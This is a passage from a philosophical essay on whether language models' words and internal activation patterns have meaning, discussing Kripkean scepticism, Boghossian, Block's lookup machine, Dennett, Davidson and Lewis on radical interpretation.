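Søgaard suspects that most defenders of position 1 would settle for position 2 if pressed, since models draw inferences too well to be merely reciting what they have memorised. He rejects position 5, which he attributes to Coelho Mollo and Millière among others. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that training on human feedback changes none of its weights. The model before training and the chatbot after it are identical, but position 5 implies that only the chatbot's words refer. If people share copies of both files online, the words of some copies will refer and those of others won't, even though the files are identical. Søgaard finds this absurd. But a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because it has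 the wrong history, and anyone who thinks reference depends on history will expect identical files to differ in the same way.

He objects that position 4 is too generous. Under that position, a model that had learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops would count as understanding language, because it would still have the right link to human writers. He prefers a sixth position, in which both internal structure and outside history can give words their reference. For example, colour words might depend more on structure and names more on history. His objection seems right about understanding, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that a model's output has meaning, as the text on a photocopy does.

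### From the inside to the output

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend position 1. Their argument is short:

1. What someone or something produces has meaning only if the producer has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So their outputs mean nothing.

Sceptics usually argue from a model's behaviour, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that its words are meaningless because it lacks suitable internal states. Their argument assumes that these states are absent, so it can't show that the model's internal states lack content. If researchers found suitable states in a model, the argument would give no reason to call that model's words meaningless.

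They support the first premise with a version of the bat example in which the speaker is mistaken. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that. Yet most people would judge what she said to be false. Its meaning depended on what she intended, not on how her hearers interpreted it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, and they think this requires beliefs about what words mean.

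They don't require Sita to think about conventions, because her attitudes can be implicit. On their account, an implicit belief consists of internal units that correspond to things and vary with them. An implicit intention is a connection between such units and behaviour. Sita intends to talk about the animal because a thought containing her concept of the animal causes her to speak.

They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit attitudes. The software splits text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning. A transformer processes vectors the same way whether they encode sentences, chains of amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens, so any beliefs it acquired would be about tokens.

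These facts about how a model is built don't show what it develops as it learns. A brain cell also sends the same kind of pulse whether the signal began in the eye or the ear, yet people have concepts. Later layers of a network could recover words from fragments, much as a reader does from letters.

The random choice of tokens gives Hattiangadi and Schoubye a better reason not to attribute beliefs to a model. Sita may choose between several ways of saying which train to take, but they all express the same belief. A model may name one line on one run and a different line on the next, so it is hard to say which belief it has. This counts against attributing a belief when the answers vary, but not when the model gives the same answer every time.

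By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, the Golden Gate Bridge feature looks like part of an implicit attitude, since it varies with mentions of the bridge and helps cause what the model writes. They can repeat their objection that vectors allow infinitely many interpretations. But so do the units in Sita's head, if they get their content only by corresponding to things and causing behaviour. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to say what else fixes the content of her concepts and is missing from a model. Contact with actual bats is the natural suggestion, but they distinguish their argument about intentions from earlier ones that relied on the lack of such contact.

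A Sellarsian would reject their first premise, because they think a word gets its meaning from its role, without anyone having to intend anything first. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to a related view using the word "and". Someone who understands it can infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and can infer either one from "A and B". An electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same pattern, but it doesn't mean anything. They conclude that following the pattern isn't enough unless A and B already mean something. The Sellarsian can answer that A and B also get their meaning from the larger pattern, which includes the moves that connect words with seeing and acting. This is a good answer for people, but it is incomplete for a model that deals only in text, because some of those moves are missing.

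### Copies and chains

Others think that a model's words can inherit meaning from the people who wrote its training text. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop the comparison between models and photocopiers. If a biographer writes "Shakespeare" and the wind blows the page into a photocopier and sets it off, the name on the copy still refers to the poet.

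Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, which photocopiers never do. If a program picked single words at random from a library, each word would have the meaning of the one it copied. But if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be a meaningless fluke, like words drawn in sand by the wind. A program that swapped the name in the biographer's sentence for another might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but does mean something. Lederman and Mahowald explain this by saying that the second program reliably preserves the form of its input. They think that language models similarly preserve intelligibility, by which they mean whether someone could understand a string by the conventions of the language. A model produces intelligible text because it learned from intelligible text, and it would produce gibberish if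 it had learned from gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same sentences as English in the same order but gives them very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same text. They conclude that the model isn't sensitive to meaning at all.

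This is true, but it is also true of a photocopier. The machine treats a page of English\* just as it treats an identical-looking page of English, yet each copy means what its original meant, so a copier can pass on meaning without detecting it.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch uses a theory of Kripke's to reach a similar conclusion about names. Suppose that Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her only that he wasn't born in the United States. That is false, but if she then asks whether Obama is still alive, she is asking about *him*, because her use of the name belongs to a chain of communication that goes back to the people who named him.

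Kripke required each new speaker in the chain to intend to use the name as the previous one did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark has not joined the chain. According to Koch, a person who has already learned a name uses it automatically, and it is enough that she doesn't intend to use it differently. A model meets this condition if, as Koch assumes, it has no intentions. But when a person first learns the name, something has to ensure that her use will continue other people's. Her intention does this, and Koch argues that the design of the training does it for a model, since engineers build models to use words as the training texts do.

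*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that training treats those texts merely as data about sequences of words, as if someone were counting the "and"s in a philosophy book without caring what the philosopher meant. Part of its evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works, but the paper acknowledges in an appendix that this description repeats public documentation and doesn't come from introspection. The description may still be accurate, but a process such as photocopying can continue people's use of a name without handling sentences as sentences.

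Names with many bearers are more of a problem for Koch. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, there are millions of people called Muhammad. If a bank's chatbot tells one of them his credit score, the name should refer to him and not to the boxer. Koch's account explains how a model can join a chain without intending to, but the training text joins it to many chains for that name. A person's intention picks out the right one, whereas for a model the surrounding conversation would have to, perhaps through its effect on the activations. So Koch has weakened the premise that meaning requires intentions, but only by leaving some other fact to determine which bearer the name refers to.

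### The designers' intentions

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes that words need intentions behind them to refer, but that these can be the intentions of the people who built the system. Suppose a father and son are both called Samuel and share an email address. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to the father if he filled in the form, although nobody at the bank is thinking of him. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the right temperature states a truth because someone designed it to. ChatGPT's designers wanted it to give true and relevant answers, so its words refer when it works as they intended. A duplicate that came into existence by accident would state no truths.

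This works well for some ambiguous words. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that bats can. The designers wanted the chatbot to give true and relevant answers, and this answer is true and relevant only if "bats" means the animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the same exchange and agree that readers will interpret the word that way. They add that readers are only pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and they call the result ersatz meaning.

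The designers' general wish for true answers is less help in interpreting the chatbot when it is wrong. Suppose someone shows it a photograph of Sita's window, and it writes that a bat is stuck there and advises calling a wildlife rescuer. If we interpret "bat" in the way that makes the first remark true, we will take it to mean the cricket bat, as Sita's neighbours mistakenly did. The advice suggests that the chatbot has taken the thing for an animal. If anything makes the animal interpretation correct, it is a fact about the chatbot rather than its designers' hopes.

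Lederman and Mahowald have another objection. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything. Someone who thinks meaning depends on history might accept that difference, as with the forged banknote, but both models learned from the same meaningful text.

### The problem of new names

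Lederman and Mahowald also raise a problem for their own account of inherited meaning. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in the training text had used that name for him, so the model had no reference to inherit. The problem is harder if a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because the parts didn't exist before.

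They consider whether other people's intentions could fill the gap. Human feedback in training doesn't seem essential, since they expect models trained without it could do the task too. The person who wrote the prompt might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a program that strings words together at random could produce the same prompt, and they think the name would still refer.

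The remaining option is that the reader supplies the meaning, which they regard as the most promising view for someone who denies that models have intentions. They worry that it would count too many things as language. If a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using the English word. The model's case may be different, because "Committee of Public Safety" in its text descends from people's use of that phrase, while the frog's croak doesn't descend from anyone's use of "rain". The description could inherit its meaning, and a reader could then attach the new name to whoever fits the description. This implies that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody until someone reads the text, which is a drawback, though perhaps a small one for a name in a text that nobody wanted and nobody has seen.

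Lederman and Mahowald note that new names would pose no problem if models had intentions, since people introduce new names by intending to use them for something. They take this as some evidence that models do have intentions, at least for those who accept interpretationism, the view that to have a belief or desire is to be best interpreted as having it. If models do have intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise would fail, and a Gricean could accept that the outputs have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a more cautious answer, that the new names don't refer to anything but the rest of the text means what it seems to.

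## Must scepticism about words reach thoughts as well?

Suppose a sceptic has convinced Jones that nothing makes her word "plus" mean addition rather than quaddition. She might reply that she at least had addition in mind. Boghossian argued in 1989 that this reply fails if the scepticism about words is convincing. If he is right, a general doubt about what words mean extends to the internal states behind them, whether in a person or in a network. Critics reply that Kripke's demand on words makes no sense when applied to inner states.

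### Boghossian's argument

Boghossian leaves open whether words get their meaning from thoughts, as Griceans hold, or thoughts get their content from words, as Sellarsians hold. He argues that the sceptic ends up in the same place either way:

1. A sceptic about meaning claims that no fact of any kind gives words a determinate meaning.
2. If the Gricean view is right, thoughts with determinate content would be facts of the required kind. So the sceptic's claim is true only if thoughts have no determinate content.
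3. If the Sellarsian view is right, thoughts have only the content that they get from words. So if words have no determinate meaning, thoughts have no determinate content.
4. One of these views is right.
5. So scepticism about words is true only if scepticism about thoughts is true as well.

The sceptic has to work harder against a Gricean, however. A Sellarsian holds that thoughts get their content from the meanings of words, so once the sceptic has shown that nothing outside the mind fixes what words mean, doubt about thoughts follows. A Gricean holds the reverse, that words get their meaning from thoughts, so he already accepts that words have no meaning of their own. To persuade him, the sceptic needs a separate argument that thoughts have no determinate content.

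Step 4 ignores Davidson's view that belief and meaning depend on each other and neither comes first. This does little harm to the argument, because on that view a sceptic who rejects one can hardly accept the other.

The argument is also limited because it concerns only the claim that *no* fact could give words a meaning, whereas many doubts about meaning are about a particular speaker. A parrot that says "rain" probably doesn't mean anything by it, since it isn't trying to tell anyone about the weather, but it may still expect its seed. A Gricean can accept both claims, because the Gricean view doesn't imply that a creature with thoughts means something by every noise it makes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from missing intentions is also about particular speakers. Step 2 extends only doubts general enough to affect Jones's words too, so it doesn't extend their conclusion to a chatbot's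 internal states.

Step 3 also depends on a view that is implausible for many thoughts. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has suggested that to believe something is often to accept a sentence of one's own language, along with what the sentence means. Boghossian's *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited* (2019) replies that babies and many animals have beliefs without having any sentences to accept. Even an adult who looks around a room forms dozens of beliefs without accepting a sentence about each one. She could put most of them into words if asked, but she would be expressing beliefs she already had. Scepticism about words doesn't automatically extend to beliefs like these, so extending it to them depends entirely on the separate argument.

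### The same elimination, one level down

Early in Kripke's discussion, his speaker objects that she once gave herself directions for using "plus", and that they are "engraved on my mind as on a slate". Kripke answers that such directions help only if something has already fixed how to interpret them. Boghossian thinks Kripke is here extending his scepticism to thought, and he spells out the steps Kripke left implicit.

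Suppose a symbol, PLUS, occurs in Jones's head whenever she thinks about addition. Something has to make it stand for addition rather than quaddition. Her other thoughts can't do this, because their content needs the same kind of explanation. Past occurrences of the symbol, and any feelings that came with them, don't help either, just as they didn't with the word "plus". That leaves her dispositions, but these include dispositions to make mistakes.

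Boghossian's example of such a mistake is someone who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks it is a horse because it looks enough like one. On the crude theory that her inner symbol HORSE stands for whatever she is disposed to apply it to, the symbol stands for both horses and cows that look like horses in the dark, so her thought was correct. Appealing to the dispositions of her community doesn't help, because other people just like her would make the same mistake, and the symbol would still cover the cow.

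Boghossian points out that the sceptic can talk of symbols in the head without accepting the whole language of thought hypothesis. That hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that when someone thinks a thought, an inner item occurs that means what the thought means. The second is that such items are built out of meaningful parts, as sentences are built out of words. The sceptic doesn't need the second claim. Even if Jones's thought that a horse is in the field were a single item with no internal structure, one could still ask when that item is correct and what makes it so.

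The sceptic does need a bearer, though. A dispositional theory of content says that something has its content because it is disposed to occur in certain circumstances. If nothing in Jones had the content, nothing would have the dispositions, and the sceptic would have no theory to refute. Boghossian admits that someone could deny that thoughts have bearers, but he finds the assumption natural, because content occurs in a mind only when someone believes, wants, wishes for or judges something, and these states or events can serve as bearers.

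His 1990 remark that the sceptical arguments depend only on what content is like, not on what has it, is consistent with the fact that something must have the content. That thing can be of any sort, because the only feature of content the arguments use is that anything with content has conditions under which it is correct. The arguments can therefore apply to a network whose internal states few people would call thoughts.

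Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, groups Quine, Kripke and Putnam together as sources of arguments against the reality of content. The 1990 remark doesn't fit all three equally well. Putnam's permutation argument applies directly to inner symbols, since one can swap the things they stand for in the same way and every thought will keep its truth value. Quine's argument is harder to extend, because he admitted only public behaviour as evidence on the grounds that children learn words from it, and nobody learns inner symbols that way.

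### What would misusing a thought be?

Colin McGinn objected in *Wittgenstein on Meaning* (1984) that Kripke never explains how to extend the paradox from words to concepts. McGinn also doubted that anyone could do it, because he saw nothing in thought that corresponds to using a word incorrectly.

On McGinn's account, someone uses a word incorrectly if they haven't noticed that its meaning has drifted from the one they originally intended. Suppose a man learned as a boy that "livid" means ashen, but has since slipped into using it for faces that are red with rage. By his original standard, he is now misusing the word. But he can't misuse his *concept* of being ashen in this way. If he thinks of red faces, he is using a different concept, and he isn't using either concept incorrectly.

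Boghossian replies that McGinn should have considered inner symbols rather than concepts. A concept can't change its content, but an inner symbol might, just as the word "livid" did. He then gives a different reason why McGinn's kind of mistake can't occur with inner symbols. The man can intend "livid" to keep its old meaning because he can identify the word by its sound and spelling. He doesn't know what his inner symbols look like, so he can't form intentions about what they are to mean, or fail to live up to such intentions.

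Boghossian's main reply is that McGinn's account of incorrect use, which would create a problem for the sceptic, isn't what Kripke had in mind. Kripke requires that whatever gives "horse" its meaning must settle which things it is correct to call "horse", and this depends on what the word means *now*. McGinn asks only that a theory tell us whether a word means the same today as it did yesterday. Even the absurd theory that every word a person uses means whatever she last ate does that. So does the theory that meaning consists in dispositions, but Kripke appeals to correctness in order to reject that theory, so his requirement must be different from McGinn's.

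Understood in this way, the requirement applies to thoughts as easily as to words. Someone who looks at the cow and thinks it is a horse has made a mistake, whether or not she says anything and whatever she used to mean by "horse". Boghossian (1989), in his review of *Wittgenstein on Meaning*, adds that McGinn's objection would have embarrassed Kripke if it had worked. Kripke would have claimed that there are no facts about what words mean without considering the most plausible candidates, which are the beliefs and intentions with which people use them. Boghossian suspects that Kripke spent little time on thoughts because he considered the extension too obvious to need much discussion.

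Two years later Sartorelli (1991), in *McGinn on content scepticism and Kripke's sceptical argument*, also sided against McGinn. He noted that if McGinn were right, Kripke's argument would matter far less than Kripke thought. He argued that it extends straightforwardly to concepts, but he didn't try to decide whether it succeeds for concepts or for words. The replies to McGinn show that the argument extends to thoughts, since the sceptic can ask what makes a thought correct. They leave open whether the believer in content has a good answer.

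### Scepticism about words alone

Kripke also required that whatever fixes the meaning of Jones's word must guide her use of it. Reiland argues that this guidance constraint holds for words but not for mental content in general. He concludes that Boghossian's 1989 argument was too quick and that McGinn was essentially right, though he misdescribed what it is to use a word incorrectly.

People normally use words on purpose, and could have chosen different ones. Someone who takes an object for a table can call it an artwork to deceive a buyer. But to do anything on purpose, a person must already represent things, since she needs some idea of what she is acting on and what she wants to bring about. If representing things were always a further action done on purpose, it would require earlier representations, and she could never start. Some of it therefore has to be sub-personal, meaning that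 it happens in her without being something she does.

Kripke also used a variant of quaddition, the "tabair", which is any table that isn't at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair that is. When Jones glances at a table in her kitchen, something has to make it true that her mind classifies it as a table and not as a tabair. But her visual system doesn't classify it on purpose, so it is pointless to ask what guided the system or what made the classification rational from the system's own point of view. One can only ask whether the classification was correct and what made it so.

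Reiland adds that some words have meanings without representing anything. "Ouch!" and "Goodbye!" aren't true or false of things, but there are right and wrong occasions for using them, and a sceptic can ask what makes an occasion right. So the puzzle about words is more than the puzzle about representation applied to noises and marks.

If the guidance constraint doesn't apply to mental content, several answers to the sceptic that are weak for words become more plausible. One is Lewis's view that addition is a better candidate than quaddition because it is more natural. Carla Merino-Rajme objected that people have no access to facts about naturalness and so can't use them as a guide. This is a good objection if Lewis was explaining how people use words, but irrelevant if he was explaining what their minds represent. Another answer is that being conscious of a property makes a person's mental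 state about that property. Kripke complained that Jones couldn't learn from any experience what to do in a new case, but a theory of what a mental state is about doesn't have to provide such guidance. Reiland doesn't claim that these theories are true, only that the guidance constraint gives no reason to reject them.

He recognises an intermediate case. Someone who silently works out whether a whale is a fish seems to be guided by her grasp of what a fish is, so a puzzle about guidance may arise for this sort of conscious thinking. It still differs from speech, because she can deliberately misuse the word "fish", as when she tells a child as a joke that a whale is a fish, but she can't deliberately misapply the concept in her own reasoning.

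Reiland infers that even a Gricean could be sceptical about words without first being sceptical about thoughts. This is less clear, because if Jones's thoughts have determinate content, she can intend to use "plus" for addition, and intentions seem to be the sort of thing that guides people. Reiland himself sees no problem in explaining guidance once we take mental content and inference for granted. A sceptic about words alone would need to show that an intention with determinate content could still fail to guide someone.

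Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, comes close to providing such an argument. Suppose a man intends to answer every email as soon as he receives it. To act on this intention he has to notice that an email has arrived and conclude that he should answer it:

1. If an email has just arrived, answer it.
2. An email has just arrived.
3. So answer it.

In drawing this conclusion, he follows another rule, which allows him to infer "do A" from "if C, do A" and C. If following a rule always means acting on an intention to follow it, he must also intend to follow this one. Applying that intention requires another inference, which requires another intention, and so on without end.

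The puzzle is how he gets from a rule he understands to the action it requires. This is a puzzle about guidance, and it doesn't make the content of his intention indeterminate, since it is quite clear that he ought to answer the email. Applied to Jones, it would make it hard to explain how meaning addition leads her to say 125, but it would give no reason to think that she might mean quaddition instead. A sceptic could insist that nothing counts as meaning unless it guides, and conclude that Jones's word has no meaning. That would be scepticism about words alone, but it wouldn't show that several meanings fit her equally well. On the Gricean view, if her thoughts are determinate and she intends to use the word for addition, it is hard to see how the word could still be indeterminate between addition and quaddition.

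### Boghossian's second thoughts

Boghossian noted this difference between inner symbols and public words in 1989. He held that following a rule is something people do intentionally. Intentions themselves have content, so inner symbols can't get their content from someone following rules for their use without starting a regress. He concluded that Kripke's problem is how anything can have conditions of correctness, which arises for words and thoughts alike, and that calling it the problem of rule-following is a mistake. Reiland draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. He holds that the problem about words is the problem of rule-following, and that the question about content only resembles it.

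By 2005 Boghossian had concluded from the email regress that people must follow some rules without intending to. This removed his reason for denying that inner symbols get their content from rules. He found it tempting to say that we grasp the inner counterparts of words like "and" and "if" by reasoning with them according to certain rules. On that view, some inner symbols are more like public words than he had thought.

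In his 2019 essay, Boghossian separates two things that philosophers had often treated as one. If a woman means green by "green", her word is correct when she applies it to green things. Her grasp of its meaning also gives her a reason to use that word, rather than another, to express her belief that a thing is green. He compares this with perception. Seeing that it is raining can justify a belief, although the idea of seeing isn't normative. Similarly, a word's meaning could determine when the word is correct but leave open how grasping that meaning justifies anyone in using it. He now considers explaining this justification the really difficult problem about meaning. He also notes that inner symbols can't share this structure with public words, for the reasons he gave in 1989. This fits badly with what he had been inclined to say in 2005.

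Reiland cites the 2019 essay as evidence that Boghossian has changed his view. The essay does say that the hardest part of the problem arises only for public words. But it doesn't withdraw the claim that meaning and content stand or fall together, and Boghossian could still defend that claim for correctness while giving it up for justification. Others have also come to separate the two subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* treats the dispute over whether linguistic meaning is normative separately from the one over mental content, and reports little consensus on either.

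### An activation pattern

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations in a model that takes both pictures and text. The pattern is strong when the model receives a photograph of a horse or a sentence about one. It is also strong for a few photographs of cows at dusk.

Boghossian's argument requires only that a bearer of content occur in some circumstances and not in others, as the pattern does. The network doesn't need a language of thought, or anything that deserves to be called thinking. A sceptic can therefore ask what makes the pattern stand for horses rather than for anything that is either a horse or a cow at dusk.

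It may be unclear exactly what has the content. Elek Lane has raised a similar problem about words. A theory of meaning that appeals to someone's dispositions to use the *same* word assumes that various noises count as the same word, and perhaps they do only because the speaker follows a rule for grouping them. Reiland doubts that this problem affects mental symbols, since a mind is unlikely to group those by following a rule, although he grants that it isn't easy to say what makes two of them the same. In a network, researchers choose a direction in the space of activations and decide how strong a response counts. If their pattern turns out to be an artefact of the method, it isn't what has the content, but the sceptic can ask the same question about whatever else is supposed to have it, such as all the activations in a layer taken together.

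The guidance constraint doesn't apply to the pattern, even if the model has intentions. Those intentions would have to consist of internal states or depend on them, so the states can't all get their content from the model's using them on purpose. A researcher who strengthens the pattern to make the model write about horses does use it on purpose, but she is guided by her own idea of what it stands for. If the pattern has content for the network, that content doesn't come from her idea.

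Most of Kripke's objections don't rely on guidance, and those can still be raised against an activation pattern.

| Objection | Does it apply to an activation pattern? |
|---|---|
| Past use fits more than one meaning | Yes. The inputs that have activated the pattern so far fit many contents. |
| Instructions need interpreting | Yes, if someone explains the pattern's content by citing another state whose content is just as open. |
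| Simplicity only helps in choosing between hypotheses about the facts | Yes, but Lewis's appeal to naturalness avoids it, and lack of guidance no longer counts against Lewis. |
| Dispositions are finite | Yes, though the objection may have an answer. |
| Dispositions include mistakes | Yes. |
| No experience shows a speaker how to go on | No. But the theory that consciousness fixes content helps a network only if it is conscious. |
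| Dispositions don't guide or justify anyone | No. |

Boghossian wasn't convinced in 1989 by the objection that dispositions are finite. Scientists state laws for ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. Likewise, we might say what someone would do with unlimited time and memory without knowing everything else about her in that condition. But some idealisations aren't legitimate. A tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster. Boghossian said that nobody had a systematic account of which idealisations are legitimate, and he left it to Kripke to show that this one isn't. His later reply to Blackburn took a harder line. It is similarly unclear whether a version of a network that could take in much longer inputs would show what the pattern would do in new cases or would just be a different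 network.

The problem of error is more serious for the horse pattern. If the pattern stands for whatever activates it, its responses to cows were correct. Anyone who counts them as mistakes has to say which of the network's dispositions determine the pattern's content, without assuming that the pattern stands for horses. Boghossian required this of any dispositional theory. He also required the theory to show why the selected dispositions deserve to be called a standard of correctness, which he described as something we would be "inherently motivated to satisfy". The motivation requirement looks like the guidance constraint again, and it makes little sense for an activation pattern.

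A theory must still explain how the pattern can be wrong even if nobody is trying to get it right. Boghossian thought that a standard might conceivably come from the proper functioning of the mechanisms that produce a response, if proper functioning could be defined without mentioning content. If such a theory works, Kripke's sceptic could be easier to answer about internal states than about words, because the theory would have to account only for correctness.

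Not all doubts about a chatbot's words extend to its internal representations. Someone may say that the chatbot's "horse" means nothing because the chatbot has no point of view from which using the word could be rational. That leaves open what the internal pattern behind the word is about. Someone else may say that the meaning of "horse" is indeterminate because the chatbot is disposed to apply the word to certain cows as well as to horses, and nothing makes it a mistake to apply it to the cows. If the internal pattern responds to the same cows, that doubt applies to it too.

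## Does it matter whether behaviour or internal states are taken as basic?

Two sealed boxes each have a keypad and a display. A user types in two whole numbers below 1,000, and the display shows their sum. One box looks up the sum in a table of a million answers. The other adds the digits column by column, carrying where necessary. Both give the same answer for every pair of numbers and take the same time.

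To answer 68 + 57, the adding box adds 8 and 7, puts 5 in the units column and stores a 1 for the next column. That 1 seems to stand for ten. Nothing in the lookup box seems to do so, because that box goes straight from the question to the entry. Nobody could discover this difference from the answers, so a philosopher who thinks that content depends only on behaviour has to treat the boxes alike, while one who also counts what happens inside can distinguish them. The same choice affects whether indeterminacy in a chatbot's behaviour extends to its activations.

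### Content from behaviour alone

Radical interpretation means working out a system's beliefs, desires and meanings from facts described without using those notions. In Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the interpreter starts from what people say and do in various circumstances and tries to work out their beliefs and meanings together.

Quine and Davidson hold that there is nothing more to what someone means than an ideal interpreter could learn by interpreting his behaviour. On this view, a person's internal states have content only through the best interpretation of what he does. If two interpretations are equally good, the content of his internal states is indeterminate between them. Studying his neurons cannot settle the matter, because they are relevant only through their effects on his behaviour.

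Davidson wasn't alarmed by this, because he thought rival interpretations were different ways of stating the same facts, just as different sets of numbers can record the same preferences. Suppose a woman prefers plums to pears and pears to apples, by equal amounts. We can record how much she values apples, pears and plums as 1, 2 and 3, or equally well as −17, −2 and 13. Nobody concludes from this that some fact about her preferences is unknowable.

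Daniel Dennett also started from behaviour, but he was interested in predicting it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises the three stances he describes. In the physical stance, we predict what the adding box will do from the currents in its circuits. In the design stance, we assume that the box works as its makers intended. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that believes someone typed 68 and 57 and wants to display the total. The intentional stance adds nothing useful to the design stance for a calculator, but it is often the only practical way to predict what a person will do.

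An observer who takes the intentional stance works out which beliefs and desires an agent ought to have, given its situation and interests, and predicts that it will act on them. In a pub showing a football match, for example, she will expect the football fans to know the score, but not necessarily the people arguing about politics. Dennett held that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, because it is a fact that this strategy works on some systems, but he also held that we can detect beliefs only by using the strategy. The strategy works equally well on both boxes, so if either of them has beliefs, they have the same ones.

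In a comment on jbkjr's summary, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that success so far gives no reason to expect the strategy to work in new circumstances. jbkjr replies that we can demand a model that predicts those too, but agrees that such a model must mirror what causes the behaviour. If an engineer altered both boxes to accept four-digit numbers, the adding box might add another column, while the lookup box would have no entry to copy. Someone who takes behaviour as basic therefore still has a reason to look inside, which is to find evidence about future behaviour. On her view, though, nothing she finds could show that two boxes with the same dispositions differ in content.

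### Block's conversation machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one might be intelligent. By intelligence Block meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

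The usual objections to behaviourism concern states like pain, and they don't carry over easily to intelligence. People with enough self-control could be in pain without ever showing it, and a good actor can show pain he doesn't feel. But it is hard to see how something unintelligent could imitate intelligence perfectly, since the imitation itself would seem to require intelligence.

Block therefore imagined a case without pretence, a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. It could talk about anything, but Block concluded that it wouldn't be intelligent, because it would only be looking things up.

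Block claimed only that some ways of producing the right behaviour, such as looking up every reply, don't count as intelligence. He didn't think that a mind has to work like ours. Suppose we met Martians who could write for our journals and make films we enjoyed, and then discovered that they translate English into an artificial language before drawing any inferences. It would be chauvinistic to conclude from this that they weren't intelligent.

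One might reply that no such machine could exist. Even a table of sums for numbers of up to fifteen digits would need 10³⁰ entries, so a device that reliably adds such numbers can't be looking up the answers. This makes behaviour good evidence of what is happening inside, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists in behaviour. If intelligence consisted in behaviour, it wouldn't matter how the device produced its answers.

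Block's argument is about intelligence, so it doesn't show that a lookup table's states have no content. The entry "125" may well stand for 125. But the argument makes it hard to insist that two systems must be alike in their internal content just because they give the same answers.

Something like both boxes has occurred in a single network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on modular addition, in which totals start again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised the sums it was trained on, getting all of those right but few others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method that also worked on new sums, and it later lost the memorised answers. Its answers to the training sums were correct both before and after the change, so only testing it on new sums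 or looking inside it could reveal the difference.

### Everything physical about Karl

Lewis's *Radical interpretation* (1974) gives the interpreter far more to work with. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what each particle in his body is doing, what has happened to him and what he would do in other circumstances. From this she has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

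Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone could discover those facts. He assumes that two physically identical Karls couldn't differ in what they believed, and that anything about Karl's mind that the physical facts leave open is indeterminate. He proposes six principles linking the two sets of facts.

| Principle | What it requires |
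|---|---|
| **Charity** | Karl believes and wants what we think he should, given the life he has led. |
| **Rationalization** | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. |
| **Truthfulness** | Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of one another. |
| **Generativity** | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences. |
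| **Manifestation** | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes. |
| **Triangle** | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. |

Lewis would first work out a speaker's beliefs and desires, treating his speech like any other behaviour, and only then work out what his words mean. Davidson begins with the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis suspects that Davidson's problem, taken by itself, is severely indeterminate, even if the full problem has a fairly determinate solution. Any indeterminacy in Davidson's problem may therefore come from the constraints he leaves out.

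The boxes differ physically, so Lewis can say that they differ in content. But his six principles concern Karl's behaviour, his speech and the evidence he has had, not what goes on inside his head. An interpreter who used only these principles would still have to treat the two boxes alike, even if she knew every detail of their circuits. Internal facts would make a difference only if a further principle made them relevant.

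Lewis supplied such principles in his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. He says that an interpretation should pair attitudes with physical states, and that it should work well for everyone of Karl's kind, not just Karl. He compares this with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. A defective 58C in the same state also has that number in register 17, even if the state has different effects in that calculator.

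Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) adds principles of fit for individual states. An intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up. If round things in front of the eyes typically cause a state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round.

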